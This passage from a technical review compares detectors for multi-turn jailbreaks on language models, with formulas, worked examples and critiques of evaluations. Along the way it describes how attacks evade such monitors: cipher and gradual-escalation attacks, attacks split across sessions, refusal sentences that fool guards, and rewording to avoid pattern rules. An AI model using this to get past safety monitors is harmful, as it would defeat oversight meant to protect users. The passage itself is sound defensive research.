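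### JDPI: comparing a conversation with known examples

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) reports a clear benefit from using conversation history. Its detector, JDPI, classifies a text by how close it is to known harmful and harmless examples.

A sentence encoder first turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Qiu and Li train this encoder on pairs of examples, so that texts with the same label move closer and texts with different labels move apart. They then sort the harmful examples into between 4 and 12 clusters, and do the same with the harmless ones. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. For a new text, JDPI measures the distance $d_h$ to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one, and converts them into a score:

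$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

The score is 0.5 when the two distances are equal and rises as the text gets closer to the harmful prototype. $T$ controls how quickly it rises.

The multi-turn test used 568 harmful and 328 harmless conversations from a public collection called TomGibbs. About half of the harmless ones contained harmful words but had an innocent purpose. JDPI scored each conversation turn by turn and flagged it if any turn raised an alarm.

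| Text that JDPI read | False positive rate | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 51.22% | 6.34% |
| All user messages so far | 21.95% | 4.23% |

The result may not apply to gradual escalation, where each message makes sense on its own. The attacks in TomGibbs are ciphers, in which the user replaces harmful words with harmless ones and spreads the instructions over several messages. A later message may make no sense without the key from an earlier one, so a detector needs the history.

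The threshold may also have favoured the longer text. Qiu and Li chose it on complete prompts, which contain the whole attack in one message. The accumulated history resembles such a prompt by the last turn, but a single message from the middle of the conversation doesn't. A second classifier with the same encoder had a false positive rate of 11% on complete prompts, but its threshold transferred so badly to the turn-by-turn test that it flagged every harmless conversation, with or without history. Comparing AUROCs would have separated the benefit of history from the effect of the threshold, but the study reports only fixed-threshold results for this test.

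### DeepContext: carrying a memory from turn to turn

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running memory of the conversation instead of rereading it. The team works at Highflame, an AI security company that calls the detector a cornerstone of its security pipeline.

DeepContext encodes each new user message as a vector $e_t$, giving more weight to words that matter for safety. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, then updates the memory $h_t$:

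$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ combines the new message with parts of the old memory. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the matching memory entry the network replaces. An entry near 0 keeps most of the old value, so a suspicious early question can still affect the score many turns later. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

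The last stage takes the memory and the vector for the current message and outputs a probability of harm. Passing that vector in directly is one way to address the dilution problem, because the detector can then use earlier messages without the history obscuring an openly harmful request in the latest one.

The company tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn attacks, including 35 from MHJ, and 800 innocent conversations. It reports an F1 of 0.84. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are attacks:

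$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DeepContext had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86% on a test in which a fifth of the conversations were attacks. This implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%. If only one conversation in 100 were an attack, the same detector would have a precision of about 19%.

The next best detectors, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.3, reached an F1 of 0.67. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepContext's memory, but they didn't test DeepContext without it. DeepContext also came first on JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the runner-up. Memory can't help on a single prompt, so at least some of the advantage probably comes from the encoder or the 437,058 training conversations. The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven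 turns against four for the innocent conversations, and the recurrent network may have learned to treat length as a warning sign.

The same study tested four language models as detectors, once with the full conversation and once with only the last five turns. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Detector | Last five turns | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.58 |
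| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

None of them gained from the full conversation, and Llama Guard 4 lost the most. A five-turn window still contains a lot of context, so these results don't show that the current message alone would have been enough.

### The hierarchical model: summaries first, details when needed

Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, a cloud security company, built a detector that reads both sides of the conversation. It counts each user message or reply as a turn, keeps the latest 24 turns, and cuts each one off at 256 tokens.

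In the first stage, an encoder processes each message separately, along with a marker for who wrote it, and produces one summary vector for the message and one vector for each token. The second stage puts the summaries in order, adds information about position and speaker, and applies attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. Attention between the summaries lets the detector relate one message to another, such as a refused request and a later return to the same subject. The second stage can also use the token vectors to pick out a phrase missing from a summary. A final layer turns the result into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

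The team tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They left out the target's final reply but kept its earlier replies.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.514 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.523 |

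Reading the full conversation made almost no difference to Llama 3.3 70B's results. This is only a rough test of context length, because the two versions also used different instructions. With the full conversation, the model judged the user's intent, the potential harm and any known jailbreak patterns separately, and two of the three judgments had to be positive.

The hierarchical model also had an advantage in its training data. Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations, many of which came from the same public sources as the test or used the same types of attack. They removed conversations with matching openings or endings, which prevents direct copying but leaves similarities of style. Claude and Llama were not trained on this collection.

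### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how a detector combines the messages it reads. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second stage of their model with a plain average of the message summaries, recall on the same conversations fell from 92% to 76%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. An average gives a harmful message no more weight than the harmless ones around it, so it dilutes the harmful message much as GradSafe's joined text does. Attention can learn to give that message more weight, whereas fixed rules for combining scores, such as taking the average or the maximum, involve no such learning.

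Differences in training are another likely reason. GradSafe's reference direction comes from single unsafe prompts, whereas DeepContext and the hierarchical model learned from large collections of conversations. Sheta and Masoudi tried building a reference direction from multi-turn attacks and found no improvement, but that test had only 20 attacks and 20 innocent conversations.

How much a detector should read also depends on the kind of attack. If one message contains a plain harmful request, as in MHJ's direct requests, the rest of the conversation adds little except noise. In a cipher attack, a message's meaning depends on the earlier messages. In a successful Crescendo attack, even all of the user's messages together may hold too little evidence, so adding the model's replies may help more than adding older user messages.

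Neither security company retrained its network on the last message alone, so their results don't show how much the earlier messages contributed. They show only that a detector can read a long conversation and still perform well on the companies' tests.

### What replies add, and how they can mislead

Replies can contain the clearest evidence of an attack, but they are harder to judge. Qiu and Li measured an AUROC of 0.877 for JDPI on BeaverTails, a collection of question-and-answer pairs, compared with about 0.99 on two collections of prompts.

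A reply can also contain misleading signs of safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) took replies that people had labelled harmful and inserted a short sentence declining the request. They left the harmful content unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". Most of the team works at Alibaba, which develops Qwen3Guard, one of the nine guards tested.

WildGuard normally caught 67% of the 282 harmful replies in one test set. At least one of three refusal sentences, when added at the beginning, changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of all the replies. If an attacker could always get the most effective sentence into the reply, WildGuard's recall would drop to about 30%. Unrelated or neutral sentences in the same place changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts, so the refusal was responsible. For the larger versions of both Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusal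 sentences at the beginning changed the verdict to harmless for about 6% of the replies. For Llama Guard 3, this rose to 11% when the sentence came at the end.

WildGuard's training data may explain this. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", and it includes no replies that refuse and then help anyway. A guard trained on it can therefore learn that a refusal phrase means a safe reply. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies were much less sensitive to these phrases. Their verdicts changed in 5 to 6% of cases, only slightly more often than with neutral sentences.

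Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining, by identifying the parts of each guard associated with the mistake and switching them off. Across seven guards, the average share of verdicts that an opening refusal sentence could change fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised harmful replies and real refusals about as well as before.

The experiment used single prompts and replies, but the problem could be worse in a gradual attack. A target may refuse one request, answer a milder one, and later give the harmful material. A guard that reads the full conversation then receives both a real refusal and the harmful reply. It is unknown whether a refusal several turns back also lowers the guard's score. Targets also often add a warning or partial refusal to an answer, which gives the guard the same misleading signal without any effort by the attacker.

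### Attacks split across several sessions

Even a complete session may not contain enough evidence. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues identify attacks split over separate sessions as the limit of session-level detection, because each session contains only a harmless-looking part of the goal. If an innocent user could have had the same session, a detector that reads only that session can't tell the two users apart, even with a better classifier or a longer memory within the session.

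Attacks that run several branches of one conversation are easier to link than split attacks, whose parts may have no text in common. The branches often share an opening or a goal, though each may look ordinary until the operator compares it with the others.

To detect a split attack, a monitor would have to link the sessions, keep both the partial requests and the answers, and recognise what the answers provide when combined. When AI agents can use files, one session may leave a piece of the attack in a document that another session later opens, so the monitor has to track documents as well as chats. If an attacker combines the answers on their own computer, the operator has no record of that step. Using several accounts also makes the sessions harder to link.

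Li, Wulianghai and colleagues argue for monitoring across sessions, but their survey gives no recall or false positive rate for it. They tested only attacks within a single conversation, because they found no implementations of attacks split across sessions that were suitable for controlled tests. False positives could be a serious problem for a monitor that links sessions, since a chemist or security engineer may also ask many separate questions about one sensitive subject over several weeks.

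## How can weak signals be added up over turns?

DeepContext and the hierarchical model learn from examples how to combine the messages in a conversation. An operator can also use an ordinary guard to score each turn separately, then combine the scores with a fixed rule. This takes little computation, and anyone can work out afterwards why an alarm went off. It is hard, though, to find a rule that reacts to several mildly suspicious turns without flagging everyone who discusses a sensitive subject.

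The four invented conversations below show how the rules differ. The numbers are a guard's scores for each turn.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack that climbs gradually | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| B: innocent, on a sensitive subject | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C: attack that comes suddenly | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
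| D: innocent student going deeper into a subject | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

### The maximum

The simplest rule uses only a conversation's highest score, so it raises an alarm as soon as one turn exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags A and C but not B or D. Both alarms come at turn 5, when the user has already reached the endpoint. The scores of 0.20 and 0.55 in conversation A do not affect the result.

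This rule also misses any attack in which no single turn exceeds the threshold. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation and define it by three conditions:

$$y(S) = 1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

The first condition is that conversation $S$ as a whole breaks the safety policy. The second is that every turn's own score $g$ stays below the threshold $\tau$, which is exactly when the maximum rule raises no flag. The third is that some other score $G$, which also takes the earlier turns into account, reaches its own threshold $\theta$. For example, a user may split a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer.

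Lowering the threshold catches some of these attacks, but at 0.25 the maximum rule would flag conversation B on its first turn.

### The averaging ceiling

An average uses every turn, but it can never exceed the largest score. Let $M$ be the largest of the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, and let the weights $w_i$ be positive. Since every $s_i$ is at most $M$,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i w_i M}{\sum_i w_i} = M$$

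If every turn scores below the threshold, the average does too, however long the conversation lasts. Four turns at 0.5 average 0.5, and so do twenty. At the same threshold, the average therefore can't catch any attack that the maximum misses.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves this for the case of equal scores and examines an average that favours recent turns, with weights rising evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. For conversation A it gives

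$$\frac{1(0.02) + 1.25(0.05) + 1.5(0.20) + 1.75(0.55) + 2(0.90)}{7.5} = 0.42$$

The results for B, C and D are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.09. All four are below 0.7, so the rule misses both attacks. A lower threshold can't fix this, because innocent conversation B scores higher than attack C.

Corll also tested the average on nine handwritten attacks. Five of them contained a suspicious phrase in every user message but scored only 0.3 to 0.5. Corll overstates the problem in one place by equating a conversation that scores 0.5 on every turn with one that is clean except for a single suspicious turn. In a four-turn conversation, a single turn scoring 0.5 gives an average of at most 0.17. The average rises with the share of suspicious turns, but not with their number.

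### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's alternative starts with the maximum and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\bigl(1,\; \text{peak} + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(k-1) + \beta_e + \beta_r\bigr)$$

The peak is the highest score of any turn, $m$ is the share of turns that score above zero, and $k$ is the number of different kinds of suspicious phrase found. If none are found, the term containing $k$ is zero. The bonus $\beta_e$ is 0.2 if the scores have risen strictly over at least the last three turns, and $\beta_r$ is 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. Each bonus is otherwise zero. The alarm level is 0.7.

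The turn scores come from a search for fixed phrases, such as claims of special authority or orders to adopt a new role. The whole calculation takes microseconds and needs no language model. Corll designed it for proxies, programs that pass messages between an application and a chat model.

Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, enough to trigger an alarm. But the accumulation term is based on an average. The share of suspicious turns can't exceed 1, so two suspicious turns out of two add the same 0.45 as twenty out of twenty. The score therefore still has a ceiling, though a higher one. Harmless turns also lower the share, and Corll attributes 15 of the formula's 54 misses to harmless opening turns.

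The formula needs a small adjustment for the example, because a phrase search scores most harmless messages at exactly zero and a guard usually doesn't. If we count scores below 0.10 as zero and assume that only one kind of phrase appears, conversation A reaches 0.55 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.975 at turn 4. C triggers an alarm at turn 5, and D never exceeds 0.53. B triggers a false alarm with a score of 0.75 at turn 2, the first turn on which the formula runs.

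In Corll's main test, the formula detected 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 innocent conversations. Nearly all the innocent conversations were real ones from WildChat. The attacks were synthetic. Corll assembled 579 of them from sentences in single-message jailbreaks, choosing sentences in the categories the detector searches for. Most of these conversations repeat or combine such phrases, so they have the persistence that raises the formula's score.

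Corll also tested the method on SafeMTData, a collection of multi-turn attacks that the paper describes as Crescendo-style. Recall was 0%, and Corll left the collection out of the main results as beyond the method's scope. The messages in these attacks use innocuous language, so the phrase search finds nothing to add up, and a different rule for combining scores wouldn't help.

The 90.8% recall may be too high even for the synthetic attacks. Corll reports tuning the formula on one part of the data and testing it once on another. But the chart of the tuning runs shows the same numbers of attacks and innocent conversations as the final test, and the same results at the chosen setting. The tuning runs also show how uniform the attacks are. When the persistence factor (0.45 in the final formula) rose from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, because attacks that scored 0.3 on every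 turn all reached 0.7 at that step.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control. Each observation raises the total if it is above a baseline and lowers it if it is below. The total never falls below zero, so an attacker can't use a long harmless opening to offset later suspicious turns.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM to conversations. If $r_t$ is the risk score at turn $t$ and $\kappa$ is the baseline, the total is

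$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa\right), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a set level. The logarithm converts the score to log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. It also gives a difference between small scores more weight than an equal difference near 0.5. A rise from 0.02 to 0.05 adds 0.95 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.53 adds 0.12.

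The table shows $G_t$ for the four conversations, with a baseline of −3 (a score of about 0.05) and an alarm level of 4.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.06 | 1.67 | **4.87** | 10.07 |
| B | 2.15 | **4.31** | 6.46 | 8.61 | 10.76 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **5.20** |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.57 | 2.83 |

CUSUM flags A at turn 4, one turn before the endpoint, and C at turn 5. It wrongly flags B at turn 2, because a score of 0.30 is far above the baseline and keeps adding to the total. It never flags D, but only because D ends after five turns. A sixth turn at 0.15 would bring the total to 4.10, enough to trigger a flag.

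An operator could raise the baseline to −0.85, about the log-odds of B's scores. B would then not trigger an alarm, but A would trigger one only at turn 5, and CUSUM would miss C.

### What the optimality proof covers

Yan and colleagues describe CUSUM as provably optimal for minimising detection delay at a given false alarm rate. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a review of the theory, this result holds when independent observations arrive one at a time, following a known distribution $f_0$ until some unknown moment and another known distribution $f_1$ from then on. CUSUM adds up the log-likelihood ratio $\ln(f_1/f_0)$ of each observation. Under these conditions, it has the shortest average delay in the worst case of all rules with the same limit on false alarms. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) credits the exact result to proofs by Moustakides in 1986 and Ritov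 in 1990, also for independent observations.

SafeDream doesn't add up log-likelihood ratios. Suppose $r_t$ is an accurate probability that a turn belongs to an attack, based on that turn alone, and $\pi$ is the share of attack turns in the data. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} = \ln\frac{f_1}{f_0} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Subtracting the last term would give the log-likelihood ratio. SafeDream instead subtracts the average log-odds of innocent conversations, which is lower. Innocent observations lower the total on average in the standard version, but their average contribution is zero with SafeDream's baseline, so chance fluctuations can build up.

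For example, suppose the log-odds of innocent turns are independent and normally distributed around the baseline, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With an alarm level of 4, a standard approximation predicts a false alarm after about 15 turns on average. Raising the baseline by 1 would extend this to about 180 turns. Conversations in SafeDream's main test set last around five turns, so they are too short to reveal much of this problem.

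The turns of a conversation aren't independent either. SafeDream also bases each score on the whole conversation so far, so one suspicious message can raise several scores and count several times. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes the statistician T. L. Lai's extension of the theory to dependent observations. The extension requires the distribution of each observation given all the earlier ones, and the optimality holds only in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare. In *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Zabolotnii (2026) studied CUSUM with a substitute for the log-likelihood ratio. He doesn't claim that this version is optimal, and he makes no claims about dependent observations.

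The theory also assumes an abrupt change and a stream of observations that continues until the alarm. A gradual attack changes a little on every turn, and the conversation may end before the total reaches the alarm level. The attack is then missed, not just detected late as it would be in the theory. Earlier versions of Zabolotnii's paper mistakenly counted runs that ended without an alarm as detections at the last observation. When he corrected this, the detection rate on one data set fell from 100% to zero.

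### How well SafeDream works

CUSUM may still be useful without a guarantee, but tests have to show that it is. SafeDream calculates its risk score from the activations of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the total is high but below the alarm level, it also simulates how the conversation could continue. It runs eight three-turn simulations with messages from known attacks and eight with innocent messages. If the attack messages raise the total much more than the innocent ones do, it sounds the alarm early.

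| Test set | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.908 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 0.912 | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 0.915 | 89.7% | 8.0% |

Yan and colleagues used the maximum rule to combine the scores of five guards that judged each turn separately. The best of the five had an AUROC of 0.818 on XGuard-Train.

The false positive rates would probably be higher on real traffic. GPT-4o wrote the innocent conversations on the same topics as the attacks, and the team replaced any conversation in which a safety classifier flagged a turn. This may have removed conversations like B, the kind CUSUM gets wrong. Sheta and Masoudi's detector also scored much better on model-written conversations than on real ones.

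Yan and colleagues then removed the CUSUM part. Recall on XGuard-Train rose from 88.7% to 93.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. This suggests that CUSUM mostly suppresses false alarms in SafeDream, which a higher threshold might also do. If it mainly helped by adding up signals too weak to trigger an alarm alone, removing it should have lowered recall. The average of recall and the share of innocent conversations not flagged is 90% with or without CUSUM.

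### Rising scores

A rule can also look for a steady climb. The simplest version raises an alarm after three strictly rising scores. It flags A at turn 3, before any other rule does. It also flags D at turn 3, because it ignores how low the scores are. It misses C, whose only rise comes at the end.

Corll therefore uses a rise only as a bonus, which is too small to cause an alarm alone. The system in Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), *THRD*, also treats it as one signal among several. THRD rates the current message from 1 to 5, checks the history for signs of escalation, and assesses whether the last reply could help an attacker. The warnings from the history and the reply form a number $H_{i-1}$, and the risk at turn $i$ is

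$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right) H_{i-1}$$

where $R_i$ is the rating of the current message. Past warnings count in full when the message looks harmless ($R_i = 1$) and not at all when it already has the top rating. THRD then adds a fixed penalty if $F_{i-2} \le F_{i-1} \le F_i$.

Ma and colleagues call this a monotonic increase, but the inequality also holds when the risk stays the same. An innocent conversation with a risk of 1 on three turns in a row would receive the penalty, and all four example conversations would meet the condition at turn 3. Whether that leads to a refusal depends on the size of the penalty. THRD refuses every turn after the first refusal, so a single false alarm ends the conversation for an innocent user. Ma and colleagues accept this drawback for settings where security is the priority.

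THRD reduced the success rates of two automated multi-turn attacks from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. On XSTest's harmless questions, refusals rose by 2.8 percentage points for both target models. But XSTest consists of single questions, which can't trigger a rule that needs three turns, so it doesn't measure how often the penalty or the permanent refusal affects innocent conversations.

### The rules compared

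| Rule | A (attack) | B (innocent) | C (attack) | D (innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, threshold 0.7 | Turn 5 | No alarm | Turn 5 | No alarm |
| Recency-weighted average, threshold 0.7 | Missed | No alarm | Missed | No alarm |
| Peak plus accumulation | Turn 4 | False alarm, turn 2 | Turn 5 | No alarm |
| CUSUM | Turn 4 | False alarm, turn 2 | Turn 5 | No alarm |
| Three rising scores | Turn 3 | No alarm | Missed | False alarm, turn 3 |

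The rules fail on different conversations because each one responds to a different feature. CUSUM responds to persistence, which B has, and the trend rule responds to a climb, which D has. The maximum gives no false alarms here, but it detects A only at the endpoint. Combining rules doesn't avoid the trade-off, because an operator who ran CUSUM and the trend rule together would catch both attacks but also flag both innocent users.

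Four invented conversations can't show which rule is best. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum would catch A at turn 4 and still make no mistakes. It misses an attack only when the attacker keeps every turn below the threshold. Such an attacker could produce exactly the same scores as B, and no rule based only on the scores could then tell the two conversations apart. The operator would need a guard that scores the turns differently, or a rule that uses more than the scores.

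Tests of these rules also need attacks and innocent conversations of similar length, because a total has more time to grow in a longer conversation. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik found an extreme case in CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations. Every gradual attack in it has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting turns alone gives an AUROC of 1.0.

### SpecGuard: rules about events

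*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces scores with facts about what happened in the conversation. Its monitor uses fixed text patterns in Chinese and English to check for 15 such facts. Some concern the user, such as whether a message states a harmful objective or asks to continue an earlier answer. Others concern the reply, such as whether it contains procedural detail or an effective refusal.

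Ten written rules define which combinations are forbidden. Four apply within one turn, and six link one turn to the next. One of the latter is

$$\mathbf{F}\bigl(\text{harmful objective} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{continuation} \wedge \text{substantive help})\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some turn" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next turn". The rule matches if the user states a harmful objective, then asks the model to continue, and the model gives substantive help without effectively refusing. To cover longer gaps, SpecGuard uses facts that record whether an objective from an earlier turn is still active.

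Every rule requires evidence from both the user and the reply, so a suspicious question alone never causes an alarm. SpecGuard releases each reply only after checking that no rule matches. In the bank conversation, it would probably raise no alarm during the harmless phase and the gray zone. At the endpoint, it would withhold the script if the target model wrote one. Each alarm identifies the rule, the turns and the text behind it, which a numerical total can't do.

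The team also tested the four same-turn rules alone, using the same extracted facts. This isolates what the links between turns contribute.

| Test set | Recall, all rules | False positive rate, all rules | F1, same-turn rules | F1, all rules | Extra detections | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.975 | 0.981 | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.899 | 0.942 | 172 | 14 |
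| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.877 | 0.939 | 184 | 5 |

The links between turns helped on all three test sets and caused few extra false alarms. This is better evidence for combining turns than SafeDream's comparison, where recall and false positives rose together. Most detections still came from the same-turn rules. The false positive rates for SafeDialBench don't apply directly to ordinary users, because its negative cases are all conversations in which the assistant's replies broke no rule, whatever the user was trying to do.

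Corll's detector also relies on written text patterns, yet it caught nothing on SafeMTData. This is probably because its patterns match typical jailbreak phrases in the incoming messages, while SpecGuard's also cover harmful subjects and the content of the replies.

Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the monitor applies its rules exactly as written. The proof takes the extracted facts as given, so it doesn't cover a harmful objective that the patterns miss. The tests used fixed conversations from public collections, in which no attacker was trying to get around SpecGuard. Someone who knew the patterns could look for wording that they don't match, and the rules would then have no facts to apply to.

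## Do detectors respond to the climb or to the final request?

A detector that flags a gradual escalation attack may have responded to the escalation gradient, the rise in harm score from turn to turn, or only to the last message. We can't tell which from recall, because both kinds of detector would catch the attack. But a detector that depends on the last message misses any attacker who learns enough from the earlier answers and stops before making the final request.

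### Four control conditions

A tester can separate the two explanations by changing the conversation and seeing whether the score changes with it.

| Change to the conversation | Detector that reacts to the endpoint | Detector that uses the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Send the endpoint alone, as a first message | Same score as after the full climb | Lower score than after the full climb |
| Remove the endpoint and keep the climb | No alarm | Alarm, or at least a raised score |
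| Shuffle the order of the messages | Same score | Lower score |
| Use an innocent conversation of equal length that also deepens | No alarm | Possible false alarm |

If a detector still raises an alarm after the final request is removed, that doesn't prove it responded to the climb, because a single gray-zone message may be suspicious enough to trigger the alarm.

Shuffling a conversation's turns is a more specific test of whether a detector responds to their order. The highest turn score and the plain average are the same in any order, so a rule whose result changes after a shuffle must depend on the sequence. But if the detector reads text, shuffling also separates replies from the questions they answer, and the score may change because the conversation no longer makes sense. Testers can measure this side effect by also shuffling innocent conversations.

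The innocent conversations should match the attacks in length, and they should also deepen, as a student's questions do during study. If they all stay at one level, a detector can score well by flagging any conversation that deepens.

### 500 conversations from a template

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested lightweight safety classifiers that run on an ordinary processor. They count words and short phrases, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which counts are typical of jailbreaks. One is a support vector machine (SVM), which adds up the weighted counts, and another is LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

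The team built 500 attacks of five turns each. A program generated the first four turns from fixed templates, and the fifth was a harmful prompt copied from the study's test data. Both classifiers scored every user message separately.

| | LightGBM | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged at any turn | 100% | 96.0% |
| Median alarm turn | 2 | 5 |
| Flagged only at turn 5 | 3.6% | 71.2% |
| Flagged before turn 5 | 96.4% | 24.8% |

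The last row follows from the first and third. One sentence in the paper gives 96% as the share the SVM catches only at turn 5, but the paper's table shows that 96% is the share caught at any turn.

Because the classifiers score each message separately, the last row also shows what would happen without the endpoint. The SVM would miss three quarters of the attacks and LightGBM almost none. However, LightGBM can't be responding to the climb, since it never compares messages and would flag the same ones in any order.

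Majhi and colleagues conclude that the templates' wording is itself detectable because it resembles phrases in the training data. They warn that LightGBM's 100% is partly due to the fixed template, and they expect attacks written by a language model to vary more.

Another of their experiments supports this warning. They trained the classifiers on four collections of jailbreak prompts and tested them on five others. Recall was 26% for LightGBM and 27% for the SVM, compared with 96% for both when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. Most of the misses were high-confidence, so a system that passes only doubtful cases to a stronger classifier would not have passed them on.

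The templated test had no innocent conversations, so it gives no false positive rate. The reported figures imply that LightGBM flags about 2.5% of harmless single prompts. The rate could be much higher for students whose questions happen to use the same phrases as the templates.

### HoneyRoute: a rule based on the slope

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a gateway that sends suspicious requests to a decoy model, so the operator can study the attacker without exposing the real model. The gateway divides each request's risk score by the threshold to get a margin. A margin of 1 or more means the request alone is suspicious enough to divert.

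To test gradual attacks, Jin had the language model GLM-5.3 write 14 attacks of three to five turns and 30 innocent conversations. The average margin in the attacks rose from 0.94 on the first turn to 1.10, 1.23, 1.34 and then 1.51 on the fifth. In the innocent conversations it stayed between 0.92 and 0.99.

Jin measures the climb by fitting a straight line to a conversation's margins. If $m_t$ is the margin at turn $t$, and $\bar t$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over the conversation, the slope is

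$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(m_t-\bar m)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

The average slope was 0.155 for the attacks and 0.012 for the innocent conversations. The table compares rules that use the slope with rules that use only the level of risk.

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Innocent conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any margin of at least 1 | 14 of 14 | 73% |
| Accumulated suspicion | Not reported | 97% |
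| Slope of at least 0.05 and final margin of at least 1.1 | 14 of 14 | 6.7% |
| Slope of at least 0.05 and final margin of at least 1.25 | 14 of 14 | 0% |
| Live version: slope above 0.05 and current margin above 1.2 | 14 of 14 | 3.3% |

The 73% and 97% are false positive rates, not recall. The single-turn rule in the first row caught every attack, but it also flagged 22 of the 30 innocent conversations.

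Jin concludes that the trend, not the accumulated level, separates attacks from innocent conversations. But all the trend rules also require the margin to exceed a threshold set above 1. The innocent conversations average just under 1, so a rule that fires at exactly 1 will flag many of them because of small fluctuations. A higher threshold would avoid many of these false alarms even without a trend requirement.

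In Jin's follow-up test on 20 new attacks and 20 new innocent conversations, raising the single-turn threshold from 1 to 1.2 lowered the false positive rate from 65% to 15% without missing any additional attacks. A better threshold could therefore achieve most of the improvement that seemed to come from the slope in the first test.

Jin then tested the recalibrated gateway on another 35 attacks and 25 innocent conversations. Together, the single-turn and trend rules caught all 35 attacks and flagged two innocent conversations (8%). Jin doesn't report results for the single-turn rule alone on these conversations, so it's unknown how much the trend rule contributed.

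All these samples are small. A detector that catches 14 of 14 attacks could have a true recall as low as 77%, and one that catches 35 of 35 could have a true recall as low as 90%. The 6.7% false positive rate is two conversations out of 30, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 22%. Jin also chose the trend thresholds on the same 44 conversations used for the results in the table, so those results look better than they would on new data.

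The live version, which uses only the turns seen so far, flagged six of the 14 attacks before the final request and the other eight at the final request. The margin requirement explains some of the delay, since the average attack doesn't exceed 1.2 until turn 3.

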